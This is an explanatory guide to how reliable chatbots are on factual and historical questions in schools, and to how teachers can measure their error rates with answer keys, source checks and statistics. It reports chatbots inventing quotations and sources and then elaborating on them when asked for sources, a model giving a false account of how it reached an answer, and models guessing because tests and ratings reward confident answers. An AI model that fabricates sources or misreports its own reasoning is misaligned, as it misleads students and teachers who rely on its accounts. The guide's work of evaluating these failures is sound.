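# How reliable chatbots are on factual and historical questions in education, and what search, chosen sources and checking change

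## What can go wrong when a chatbot answers a factual question

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or DeepSeek, is a program that answers questions in ordinary prose. It uses a language model, which writes text one piece at a time from patterns it learned in training. Students and teachers ask chatbots for dates, names, causes, quotations and reading lists. Many of the answers are right, but some are wrong or made up, and those read just as well as the right ones. Researchers call a fluent statement a hallucination, or sometimes a confabulation, when it has no support in what the model learned or in any material that came with the question.

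*AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (Sand, 2026) describes a small test that produced such statements. Jordan Sand, who teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University, gives students a paragraph from the wartime diary of a 16-year-old schoolgirl, Setsuko S. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019. The English translation is Sand's own, and the excerpt is not online. At the end of the spring 2026 semester, a puzzling misquotation in a student's paper made Sand wonder whether a language model had acquired the translation. So Sand asked three chatbots what Setsuko S. said in her diary about Saipan, the Pacific island that US forces took from Japan in 1944.

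The real entry is by a girl in the Shizuoka countryside who never went to Saipan and was reacting to a newspaper story about civilian deaths there. Gemini Pro described her as a typist for a company on the island and summarized her supposed experience of the battle over several paragraphs. It took the opening words of its version from an unidentified Japanese soldier's diary that popular accounts quote widely. ChatGPT produced several lines of direct quotation, all false. DeepSeek answered that there were no "widely known public records or verifiable historical sources" on the diary. When Sand asked Gemini Pro and ChatGPT for their sources, both elaborated on what they had invented. Sand attributes the battle scenes to the English-language writing that links Japan with Saipan, most of which is about the battle.

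Sand hesitates to generalize from this one question, which can't establish an error rate. A privately printed diary is also among the hardest things to ask a chatbot for. *The Implications of Fast History* (Humphries, 2026) gives a very different impression, arguing that the newest systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, can increasingly do a professional historian's research from start to finish. Humphries adds that some readers doubted whether the example behind this claim was typical of historians' work.

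OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes three possible outcomes for a question with a single right answer. The model answers correctly, answers wrongly, or abstains, which means it gives no specific answer or replies that it does not know. Sand's question got two wrong answers and one abstention. Abstaining was the best possible result, because the text was not online or, apparently, in any model's training data.

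A score that counts only correct answers hides the difference between the other two outcomes. OpenAI gives figures for two of its older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. One model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and the other, gpt-5-thinking-mini, 22%, which looks like a tie. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 26%, because the second model abstained on about half of them and the first almost never did. (Scores of this kind reward a lucky guess over an honest blank, which is one reason models guess.)

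### Memory, retrieval and tools

A chatbot with no search and no documents relies on what its model learned in training. The model learned by predicting the next word across a very large body of text, which ends at a fixed date called the knowledge cutoff. A second round of training made it helpful and willing to follow instructions. According to *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, that second round also gives the model a tendency to agree with the user.

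To answer a question, the model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the answer and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The program doesn't look anything up, so researchers call this an answer from memory, or a closed-book or parametric answer.

Memory of this kind works well for facts that the training text repeats. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that models rarely invent the capital of a country. Models are less reliable on birthdays and other one-off details, because no pattern in the text leads to the right answer. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong.

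Researchers have begun to trace what leads some models to decline to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, replies by default that it has too little information. An internal signal for familiar names switches that default off, so the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but not one about the unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers turned the signal on artificially, the model answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen without interference when the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person.

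Before the model writes, retrieval software fetches passages from the web, or from a chosen collection such as an indexed course reader, and gives them to the model with the question. Having the model answer from such passages is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A teacher who pastes a chapter into the chat window is doing the fetching by hand. The model still writes one piece at a time, but the passages now influence every piece, so it can correctly state facts that are newer than its cutoff or too obscure for it to remember. The reader can also open and check the sources.

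Search also introduces new ways to fail. It may miss the right page or return an outdated one. The model may misread a good passage, or fill in from memory what the passage leaves out. Search could hardly have helped with the question about Setsuko's diary, because the web had plenty about the battle but nothing from the diary.

Chatbots may also have become less likely to decline to answer once they could search. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in May and June 2025. The chatbots refused to answer 17 of the 3,113 questions. The study also cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which chatbots gave no answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and 0% a year later, as they adopted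 live web search. Much else about the models changed in that year, so search may not be the only reason.

With tool use, the model writes a request to another program, such as a calculator, a database or a search engine, and then continues its answer with the result. For example, it can send 36 + 59 to a calculator and get back 95. Without a calculator, Claude 3.5 Haiku added these numbers by running two calculations side by side, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit.

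In the same experiment, Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it had reached 95. It described the school method of carrying the one, which it had not used. When someone asks a chatbot where an answer came from, the reply is also generated text and may be wrong. The list of sources that Sand asked for was generated in the same way.

### The errors a teacher meets

Some answers are sound except for a wrong detail. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) includes an answer from Perplexity that Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years, although he was prime minister for four of them. The Lithuanian journalist who graded the answer suspected that the error came from a source that referred loosely to his 25 years in power.

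A chatbot can also give a fact that is out of date. In mid-2025 Copilot answered that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join. Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the membership to 32. Copilot had reported its source faithfully, but the source was a news story from 2023.

Invented quotations are harder to spot because they tend to sound like the person. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave quotations from the trade union and the city council that the BBC's journalist could not find anywhere. It also misquoted the union's general secretary, changing "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but keeping the quotation marks. A student using that answer to analyze the general secretary's choice of words would be working from the chatbot's wording.

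Chatbots also invent sources. The International Committee of the Red Cross has had enough trouble with this to post a warning, *Important notice*, to users of its archives. Chatbots produce catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms that have never existed, so the archive explains that a missing document does not mean it is withholding one. The notice goes too far in stating that such tools cannot indicate that no information exists, since DeepSeek did roughly that with Setsuko's diary.

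How often models invent sources varies widely between models. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search and found a fabricated reference in 10.2% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the model. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. The 26 models included small ones that few students would use, and a chatbot with search may do better.

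An answer may also cite a real source that doesn't contain the claim attributed to it. In an answer to the German broadcaster ARD, Perplexity claimed that ARD's news programme Tagesschau "describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal". The linked Tagesschau item was genuine but didn't contain that description. The answer lacked what is usually called citation support. Many people do describe Viktor Orbán's rule in those words, so a reader who knows Hungarian politics would have had no reason to open the link.

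A chatbot can go wrong when a question contains a false premise, a mistaken assumption that a good answer would correct. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked who first travelled to Mars and answers "Sarah Collins in 2022". *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on the user's own device. On 110 questions with a false premise, such as those asking about a property of something that does not exist, the model invented an answer 69.1% of the time, far more often than the other small models in the comparison.

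A chatbot can also deny that a real event happened. Two NASA astronauts spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. When Finland's public broadcaster Yle asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they had not been, and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film.

An answer can also mislead by omission, even if every statement in it is true. Asked about the climate, ChatGPT said that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. According to the source, 219 events were on record, researchers had enough information to study 29 of them in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. Because ChatGPT left out the number of events studied, the share intensified by climate change appeared to be about a ninth, rather than most of those studied.

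A chatbot's summary of a historical source may leave out the very detail that makes the source worth reading. Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*, a science news item, reports that the historian Jan Burzlaff asked ChatGPT to summarize survivors' testimonies. One testimony came from a woman who was seven at the time, and ChatGPT's summary left out that her mother had cut her own finger to give a dying child drops of blood to drink.

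### Answer keys and source checks

A teacher can test a chatbot's answers with an answer key or a source check. An answer key is a list of reference answers fixed in advance from a trusted source. In a source check, someone confirms that each cited source exists and reads it to see whether it supports the claim. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of systems that write from evidence, also treats correctness and support by the source as separate things to measure.

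Factual accuracy and faithfulness to a reference text are separate tests, because an answer can pass one and fail the other. Alansari and Luqman describe a model that correctly says that Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be right, but it is not in the reference text.

| Error | Answer key | Source check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail | Catches it | Catches it if the source is precise |
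| Outdated fact | Catches it if the key is current | Misses it if the source is just as old |
| Invented quotation | Misses it unless the key has the exact words | Catches it |
| Invented source | Misses it | Catches it, since there is nothing to open |
| Real source that does not say it | Misses it if the claim is true | Catches it |
| Accepted false premise | Catches it if the key's answer is the correction | Catches it if the checker tests the premise too |
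| Misleading omission | Misses it unless the key lists what must appear | Catches it if the checker reads the whole passage |

Checking Copilot's answer about NATO against its source would have missed the error, because the article did say what Copilot took from it. A checker would find the error only by using an answer key with the current membership or by looking at the article's date. Finding invented quotations and unsupported citations requires checking the sources, because a tool that scores well against an answer key may still produce many of them.

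In the EBU study, 31% of 2,709 graded answers had a significant problem with sourcing and 20% had one with accuracy, a category that included the wording of quotations. Most of that gap came from Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. All four had similar rates of accuracy problems. The study tested free products in mid-2025, so its results are weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026.

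A test of how chatbots handle false premises needs questions whose right answer is a correction. It also needs ordinary questions with sound premises, or a chatbot that disputes everything will score best. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* included 150 of these ordinary questions as controls. The model refused only 0.7% of them, so its problem was recognizing bad questions, not a general readiness or reluctance to answer.

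An answer key that gives only a date or name can't catch omissions, so graders need a marking scheme. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) built one for contested events. The grader sees the account that historians accept, a documented distortion of the same event, and the model's response. To pass, the response must get the core facts right, avoid supporting the distortion, and acknowledge how serious the event was and who the main actors were. It fails if it uses softened wording that plays down the harm or presents the two accounts as equally valid.

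## Measuring a tool's error rate on your own questions

Two people can report very different error rates from the same test results if they divide the number of wrong answers by different totals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gives results on AA-Omniscience, a test of hard factual questions that models answer from memory. The model answered 46.9% of the questions correctly and 26.5% wrongly, and abstained on the other 26.6%.

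The tool answered 26.5% of all the questions wrongly. It answered only 73.4% of them, so 36% of its answers were wrong. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it got 50% wrong and abstained on the rest. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, calls the share it got wrong the hallucination rate. The exact definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) also counts partly correct answers among the questions not answered correctly.

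The ranking of models by error rate can reverse depending on which total the errors are divided by. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model in the same comparison, answered about 73% of the questions correctly and 20.9% wrongly, and abstained on 5.7%.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Answers given | 36% | 22% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 50% | 79% |

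Mythos 5 makes fewer errors but has the higher hallucination rate, because it seldom abstains when it doesn't know. A teacher who wants to know how often students will get a wrong answer needs the share of all questions that the tool answers wrongly. For a student who already has an answer, the share of given answers that are wrong is more useful. The hallucination rate measures how often a tool answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it doesn't know, so it is a poor guide to how often errors happen. For example, a tool that knew 99% of the answers and guessed wrongly on the rest would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

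Some tests report a net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Sonnet 5 scores 20 points and Mythos 5 scores 53. One weakness of this measure, which *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) points out, is that a model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models tested.

Reporting all three shares (correct, wrong and abstained) is safest, because readers can calculate every other figure from them. The shares also make updates to a tool easier to judge. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more correct answers and more wrong ones.

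### Claims, answers and conversations

A chatbot's error rate depends on whether you count individual claims or whole answers. If it explains the causes of the French Revolution in eight claims and gets one wrong, the error rate for that question is 12.5% by claim but 100% by answer.

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of older models, reports error rates by claim and by answer. For the model o3, 12.7% of claims were wrong, and 22.0% of answers contained at least one major wrong claim. Answers averaged about nine claims, so if errors fell at random, about 70% of answers would contain at least one. The reported 22.0% is much lower, partly because it excludes minor errors and probably also because wrong claims cluster in the same answers.

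The share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers that contain an error can also fall at different speeds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, in conversations users had flagged for factual errors, the new model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's. Its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because they made more claims, so a student reading whole answers would hardly have noticed the improvement.

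The error rate is higher still when counted by conversation. If 5% of answers are wrong and the errors are independent, a ten-question conversation has about a 40% chance of at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The true chance is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster on difficult topics.

For short questions with one right answer, it makes sense to mark each whole answer right or wrong. For essays and long explanations, a grader needs to split each answer into claims and should report both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers with at least one error.

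### Choosing and writing the questions

An error rate applies only to the kind of questions used to measure it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) warns that its factual tests use prompts chosen because models are likely to fail on them, so the results don't show how often models make errors in everyday use. Jackson and colleagues likewise aimed for questions that only an expert could answer. A school shouldn't expect Sonnet 5 to get 26.5% of its syllabus wrong, and can find the actual rate only by testing the model on questions from that syllabus.

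A teacher who writes questions freely will tend to ask about famous events and favorite topics. Dividing the questions evenly across a grid of periods, regions and levels of obscurity prevents this. Five periods, five regions and two levels of obscurity make 50 cells, so four questions per cell make 200. The teacher should decide how obscure each fact is before the test, perhaps by whether it appears in the class textbook or only in specialist books. If there are more questions than needed, choosing among them at random keeps the teacher from picking the ones the chatbot seems likely to get wrong.

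Each question should have a single correct answer, include all the context it needs, and state how precise the answer must be. Jackson and colleagues give the example "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which has several correct answers. They revised it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. A history teacher would similarly change "When did the revolution begin?" to "In what year did the Haitian Revolution begin?"

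The teacher then writes down each reference answer, its source and any acceptable variants before seeing the chatbot's answers. The Bolsheviks seized power on 25 October 1917 by the calendar Russia then used and on 7 November by the modern one, so the answer key should accept either date if the answer names the calendar. The teacher also needs a rule for near misses. Jackson and colleagues graded "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong when the reference answer was 24.8.

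Several questions about one document provide less information about a chatbot's error rate than the same number about different documents. If a chatbot confuses one treaty with another, it may get all five questions about that treaty wrong for the same reason. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that treating related questions as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. The simplest solution is to ask one question per topic.

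The test also needs questions that can't be answered as asked. Twenty might be unanswerable, like Sand's question about the diary, and another twenty might contain a false premise, such as "In what year did Napoleon conquer Britain?" The teacher needs to score these forty separately from the 200 ordinary questions, because otherwise the overall error rate will depend on how many trick questions the test includes.

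### Multiple-choice or open questions

Old exam papers are full of multiple-choice questions, which are quick to grade but make chatbots look much more accurate than open questions do. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 2,576 medical questions, with and without answer choices. Removing the choices lowered average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the drop was statistically significant for every model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found a smaller drop, from 66% to 51%, across eleven models on a set of hard science questions.

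Lucky guesses explain only part of the gap. A model that could answer 50.9% of the questions without choices and guessed among four choices on the rest would score about 63%, not 82%. The choices also help a model recognize an answer it couldn't have produced, or rule out the others. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick answers without seeing the questions. It was right 41% of the time on a test with ten choices per question, where chance would give about 10%. This shows that the choices contain clues, though not that every chatbot uses them.

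Some of the drop may come from questions that don't work without their answer choices. For example, "Which of these was a cause of the First World War?" has dozens of right answers once the list is removed. A teacher who reuses such a question without the choices has to rewrite it so that only one answer fits.

Students mostly type open questions, so a test of a tool for students should use open questions too. *From Small to Large* found that answer choices made small models look closer to large ones, so a multiple-choice test could mislead a school that is deciding whether a cheap small model is good enough.

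### Leaked questions

A test overstates a tool's accuracy if the questions were in the model's training data or if the tool finds them on the web during the test.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied leaks through search. Their main subject was Tongyi Deep Research, a system that carries out many searches before it answers. They ran it on six sets of medical questions with search off and on, and checked the pages it found for three kinds of leak:

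- a web address that points to the test set
- a page with the wording or source passage of the question but not the answer
- a page with both the question and the answer

On MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, accuracy rose from 72% without search to 87% with it. The answers to nearly a quarter of the questions could be found online. When the system found a page of the third kind, it was usually right (97.5% of the time in the main group of such cases). But it also scored 90% on questions where its searches turned up no sign of the test set, so leaks can't explain most of the improvement unless those questions were easier. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4% on the most affected set. In a sample of 100 questions from another exam set, they found that Google's Gemini Deep Research had opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of them.

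Past papers with published marking schemes are a poor source of questions for testing a tool with search, because the tool may find the answers online. New questions that have never been online are better. If the tool lists the pages it opened, the teacher can check them for wording from the test. However, if students will be typing in past-paper questions, finding the published answers is part of how the tool will perform in use, and a separate set of past-paper questions would measure that.

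A school that reuses its test can keep half of the questions private and compare a tool's scores on the two halves. Artificial Analysis makes this comparison between its published and unpublished questions. Across 86 models, the net scores on the two sets differed by 0.2 points on average, so publication seems to have given the models little help.

### Running the test and grading the answers

The teacher asks the tool every question twice, once with search off and once with search on. Each question goes into a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Everything else should match what students will use, including any standing instructions. Jackson and colleagues, for instance, told every model to answer only if it was confident, so a school tool without that instruction may decline to answer less often. With search on, the teacher should check that the tool did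 search, since some chatbots don't search for every question.

The record should include the date, product, model and settings, because the same model name can refer to different versions. In August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while its coding tool Codex kept the July version under the same name.

The person who grades the answers shouldn't know which setting produced them. A colleague can shuffle the 400 answers and remove the links, because links would show which answers used search. The links can be restored afterwards for the source check. Short answers take perhaps half a minute each, so one person can grade 400 in an afternoon. A second person should grade some of them independently, because disagreements often reveal a bad question or an incomplete answer key.

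A language model can grade larger tests. It should get the reference answer and decide only whether the chatbot's answer matches it. Chandak and colleagues found this method much closer to human grading than letting the model judge correctness without a reference answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, five models voted on each answer, and none graded its own.

Automatic graders can be systematically biased, for example toward long or confident answers. Answers based on search may be longer, so a biased grader could create a false difference between answers with and without search. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the grader agrees closely with people, and warns against running statistical tests on the grader's raw scores.

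People can correct for the automatic grader's mistakes by also grading a random sample of the answers. Suppose the automatic grader marks 8% of all answers wrong. In a random sample of 50, it marks four wrong and people mark six. The grader's figure for the sample is 4 percentage points too low, so the corrected rate for the whole test is 12%. The full method, called prediction-powered inference, also adjusts how much weight the automatic grades get and widens the margin of error to allow for the small sample. Arawjo's software gives no result with fewer than 15 human-graded items.

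### Repeating the test

A chatbot picks among likely pieces of text, so it may answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Over a large test these changes nearly cancel out. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times on their 6,000 questions and found almost no variation in the overall score. With 200 questions the score will vary more, and a teacher may also want to know which answers change between runs.

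Asking 200 questions five times each gives 1,000 answers but covers only 200 facts. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) cites work by Evan Miller showing that the true uncertainty can be more than three times the figure calculated by treating every repeat as independent.

One sound approach is to run each setting three times and decide beforehand that the first run will count for the main comparison. The other runs show how many questions switch between right and wrong under the same setting. Counting the best of the three would understate the tool's error rate, since a student normally asks once.

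### A worked example

In this invented example, a school asks a chatbot 200 ordinary questions. Answering from memory, it gets 24 wrong (12%). With search, it gets 10 wrong (5%). "Not wrong" in the table includes abstentions, so the school would also report how many there were in each setting. Otherwise a chatbot could appear to improve just by answering fewer questions.

| | Not wrong with search | Wrong with search | Total |
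|---|---|---|---|
| Not wrong from memory | 172 | 4 | 176 |
| Wrong from memory | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Total | 190 | 10 | 200 |

A different 200 questions from the same syllabus would have given somewhat different totals. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a method that, over many such tests, captures the true error rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval suits small tests. If *p* is the share of wrong answers, *n* the number of questions and *z* is 1.96, its two ends are:

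(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives a range of about 8% to 17% for the answers from memory and about 3% to 9% for the answers with search. Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Bowyer and colleagues found that in simulated tests of 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead.

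The two intervals in the example overlap slightly, between 8% and 9%, but this is not enough to conclude that search may have made no difference. Both settings were given the same 200 questions, so their results can be compared question by question. Some questions are hard with or without search, and this comparison removes that shared difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) generally recommends paired comparisons because they make the test more sensitive without requiring more questions.

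McNemar's test is the standard paired test for right-or-wrong results. It ignores the 172 questions that were not wrong in either setting and the 6 that were wrong in both, because they can't show which setting is better. That leaves 22 questions, of which 18 were wrong only from memory and 4 only with search. If search made no difference, each of the 22 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4, in either direction, is:

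2 × (1 + 22 + 231 + 1,540 + 7,315) ÷ 2²² ≈ 0.004

The numbers in brackets count the ways 22 tosses can give zero, one, two, three or four heads. If search had no effect, a result this uneven would happen about four times in 1,000, so the school has good evidence that search helped. This figure is often misread as the probability that search is useless. Chandrahas uses this exact version of the test when fewer than 25 questions differ. Arawjo prefers mid-p, a slightly less cautious version, which gives about 0.003 here.

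The size of the improvement matters more to a school than the p-value. Search cut the error rate by 7 percentage points. Bonett and Price's method, which Arawjo recommends for paired results, gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 12 points, so the true benefit could be modest or large. The four errors that appeared only with search are worth examining because search may have caused them. They may also be chance variation between runs, which the repeated runs would help to show.

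Pairing also reduces the number of questions needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like this one, a school would need roughly 175 questions if both settings get the same ones, or about 490 (245 per setting) if each gets different ones.

The overall error rate depends on the mix of questions. Suppose 4 of the 24 errors from memory were on the 100 well-known facts and 20 were on the 100 obscure ones, so the error rates were 4% and 20%. If nine in ten of the students' real questions are about well-known facts, they can expect an error rate of 5.6% (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20%), less than half of the 12% in the test.

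The results soon become unreliable when broken down further. Each of the five periods has 40 questions. If the tool gets four wrong in one period, the interval for its error rate there runs from 4% to 23%, so the school could say little about whether the tool is worse on the Middle Ages than on the twentieth century.

If you compare enough tools, one will look impressive by chance. Six tools make 15 pairs. Under Holm's correction, a common safeguard against this problem, the strongest of the 15 results would need a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 15, or about 0.0033, so the 0.004 in the example would no longer pass. When Chandrahas applied this correction to the published scores of nine models on a test of 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were too small to rule out chance. Chandrahas had only total scores, and a paired comparison might have confirmed more of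 the gaps.

### When the tool makes no errors

If a tool answers 100 questions without an error, the simple textbook formula gives an interval of 0% to 0% for its error rate, as if the tool could never be wrong. The rule of three is more sensible. With no errors in *n* questions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 questions.

The rule comes from finding the error rate at which a perfect score becomes implausible. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent questions is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *r* gives about 3/*n*. For example, a tool with a 3% error rate would get a perfect score on about one in twenty tests of 100 questions.

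At an error rate of 3%, a year group that asked 1,000 similar questions would get about 30 wrong answers. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, a school would need to test the tool on about 300 questions and find no errors.

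## Judging answers given from memory

A school's own test gives the best estimate of how often a tool will be wrong on the school's syllabus, but published tests cover far more models and can narrow the choice before the school writes any questions. AA-Omniscience is a published test of answers given from memory, and is the source of the earlier figures for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Jackson and colleagues released the first version in November 2025, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The example questions in the grading instructions are very specialized, such as who first proposed the "fake barns"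 thought experiment in the theory of knowledge, and which Arkansas county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 court case.

The model is told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A second model compares the reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the model replies that it doesn't know who proposed the fake barn example, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the reply counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is the right answer.

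Partly correct answers and abstentions count as 0 in the net score, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above 0, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By early September 2026, the top score on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the original question set was 44, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Many of the questions had become too easy, so Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a revised set of 3,000 questions, v1.1, in October. According to its account of the methods, the revision removed the easiest questions and the 600 that were already public, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Most models score lower on v1.1 because the easy questions are gone, so comparing a new score with an old one would be misleading.

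### Results for current models

Artificial Analysis' board of 1 November 2026 ranks models by net score, share of correct answers and hallucination rate. Subtracting the net score from the share of correct answers gives the share of wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and gave a wrong answer to 11% of the questions that it didn't get right (its hallucination rate). If it got *c*% right, then:

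*c* − 0.11 × (100 − *c*) = 54

This gives about 59% right and 5% wrong.

| Per 100 questions (rounded) | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Roughly one in four of the answers it gave was wrong, compared with one in fourteen for Carbon.

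Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might deduct only half a point for a wrong answer, which would nearly tie the two models, at about 57 and 56. A student who will copy the answer into an essay unchecked is better off with Carbon, while a teacher who checks everything might prefer Fable 5.1 for its nine extra correct answers per 100.

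Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate on the November board, at 4%. Later that month Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least one of the newest models still guesses often.

A model can get a low hallucination rate without knowing much, by abstaining on nearly everything it finds hard. The lowest rate on the September board, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The rate is therefore only informative alongside the share of correct answers.

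Artificial Analysis charts relative scores for each domain, so history teachers can't tell from the chart how often a model is wrong in the humanities. In the first round of results, Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus did best in humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. The top-ranked model overall may therefore not be the best for history. The original questions were also all in English and relied heavily on American and British sources, so a good humanities score could come with weak knowledge of other regions.

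### Easier questions

Few homework questions are as hard as the one about the Arkansas farm, so error rates on ordinary schoolwork should be much lower. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 models reached an error rate of around 1% on LongFact without web browsing. LongFact asks for long answers on topics well documented on the web, and graders check each claim separately.

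At that rate, an answer with 20 claims would have about an 18% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.99²⁰), or less if errors cluster. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the best models have since become much more accurate on hard questions. On well-known topics, 1% is probably a cautious estimate of the share of their claims that are wrong.

The estimate doesn't apply to small models. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, wrote biographies from memory, and more than 70% of its claims were false. The topics differ from LongFact's, so model size doesn't explain the whole gap between the two figures. Still, a school that chooses a small model to save money or to keep data on its own computers should test it on easy questions too.

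Error rates also rise as topics become less familiar. Fan and colleagues cite a study that found more errors about people and things without a Wikipedia page.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models guess because developers train and compare them with tests that reward guessing. Later training could teach a model to abstain on birthdays and other one-off facts it hasn't learned, but most tests give no points for either a wrong answer or an abstention.

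Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing a date correctly. If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, and abstaining is better.

If the chance of being right is *p* and a wrong answer loses *k* points, a guess earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*).

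| Points lost for a wrong answer | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |

Whether a newer model scores better than an older one can depend on whether wrong answers are penalized. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 got 67.2% right, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. But it also abstained less, and its wrong answers rose from about 22% to 24% of all questions. The newer version scores higher if only correct answers count, but the two tie if each wrong answer loses a point.

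Some evidence suggests that these tests are only part of the explanation. AA-Omniscience has penalized wrong answers for a year, and its instructions say that abstaining is better than being wrong. Fable 5.1 still gave a wrong answer to about 69% of the v1.1 questions it didn't get right. This isn't decisive, because one test with a penalty may have little influence on training when many others have none. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4%, so a much lower rate is possible under the same instructions.

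Ratings of overall quality can also reward confident answers, as right-or-wrong tests do. Chen and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to get high ratings from an automatic judge, which scored the overall quality of its answers from 0 to 10. The share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1. If developers penalized wrong answers on every factual test but kept training models on ratings like these, some of the incentive to make things up would remain.

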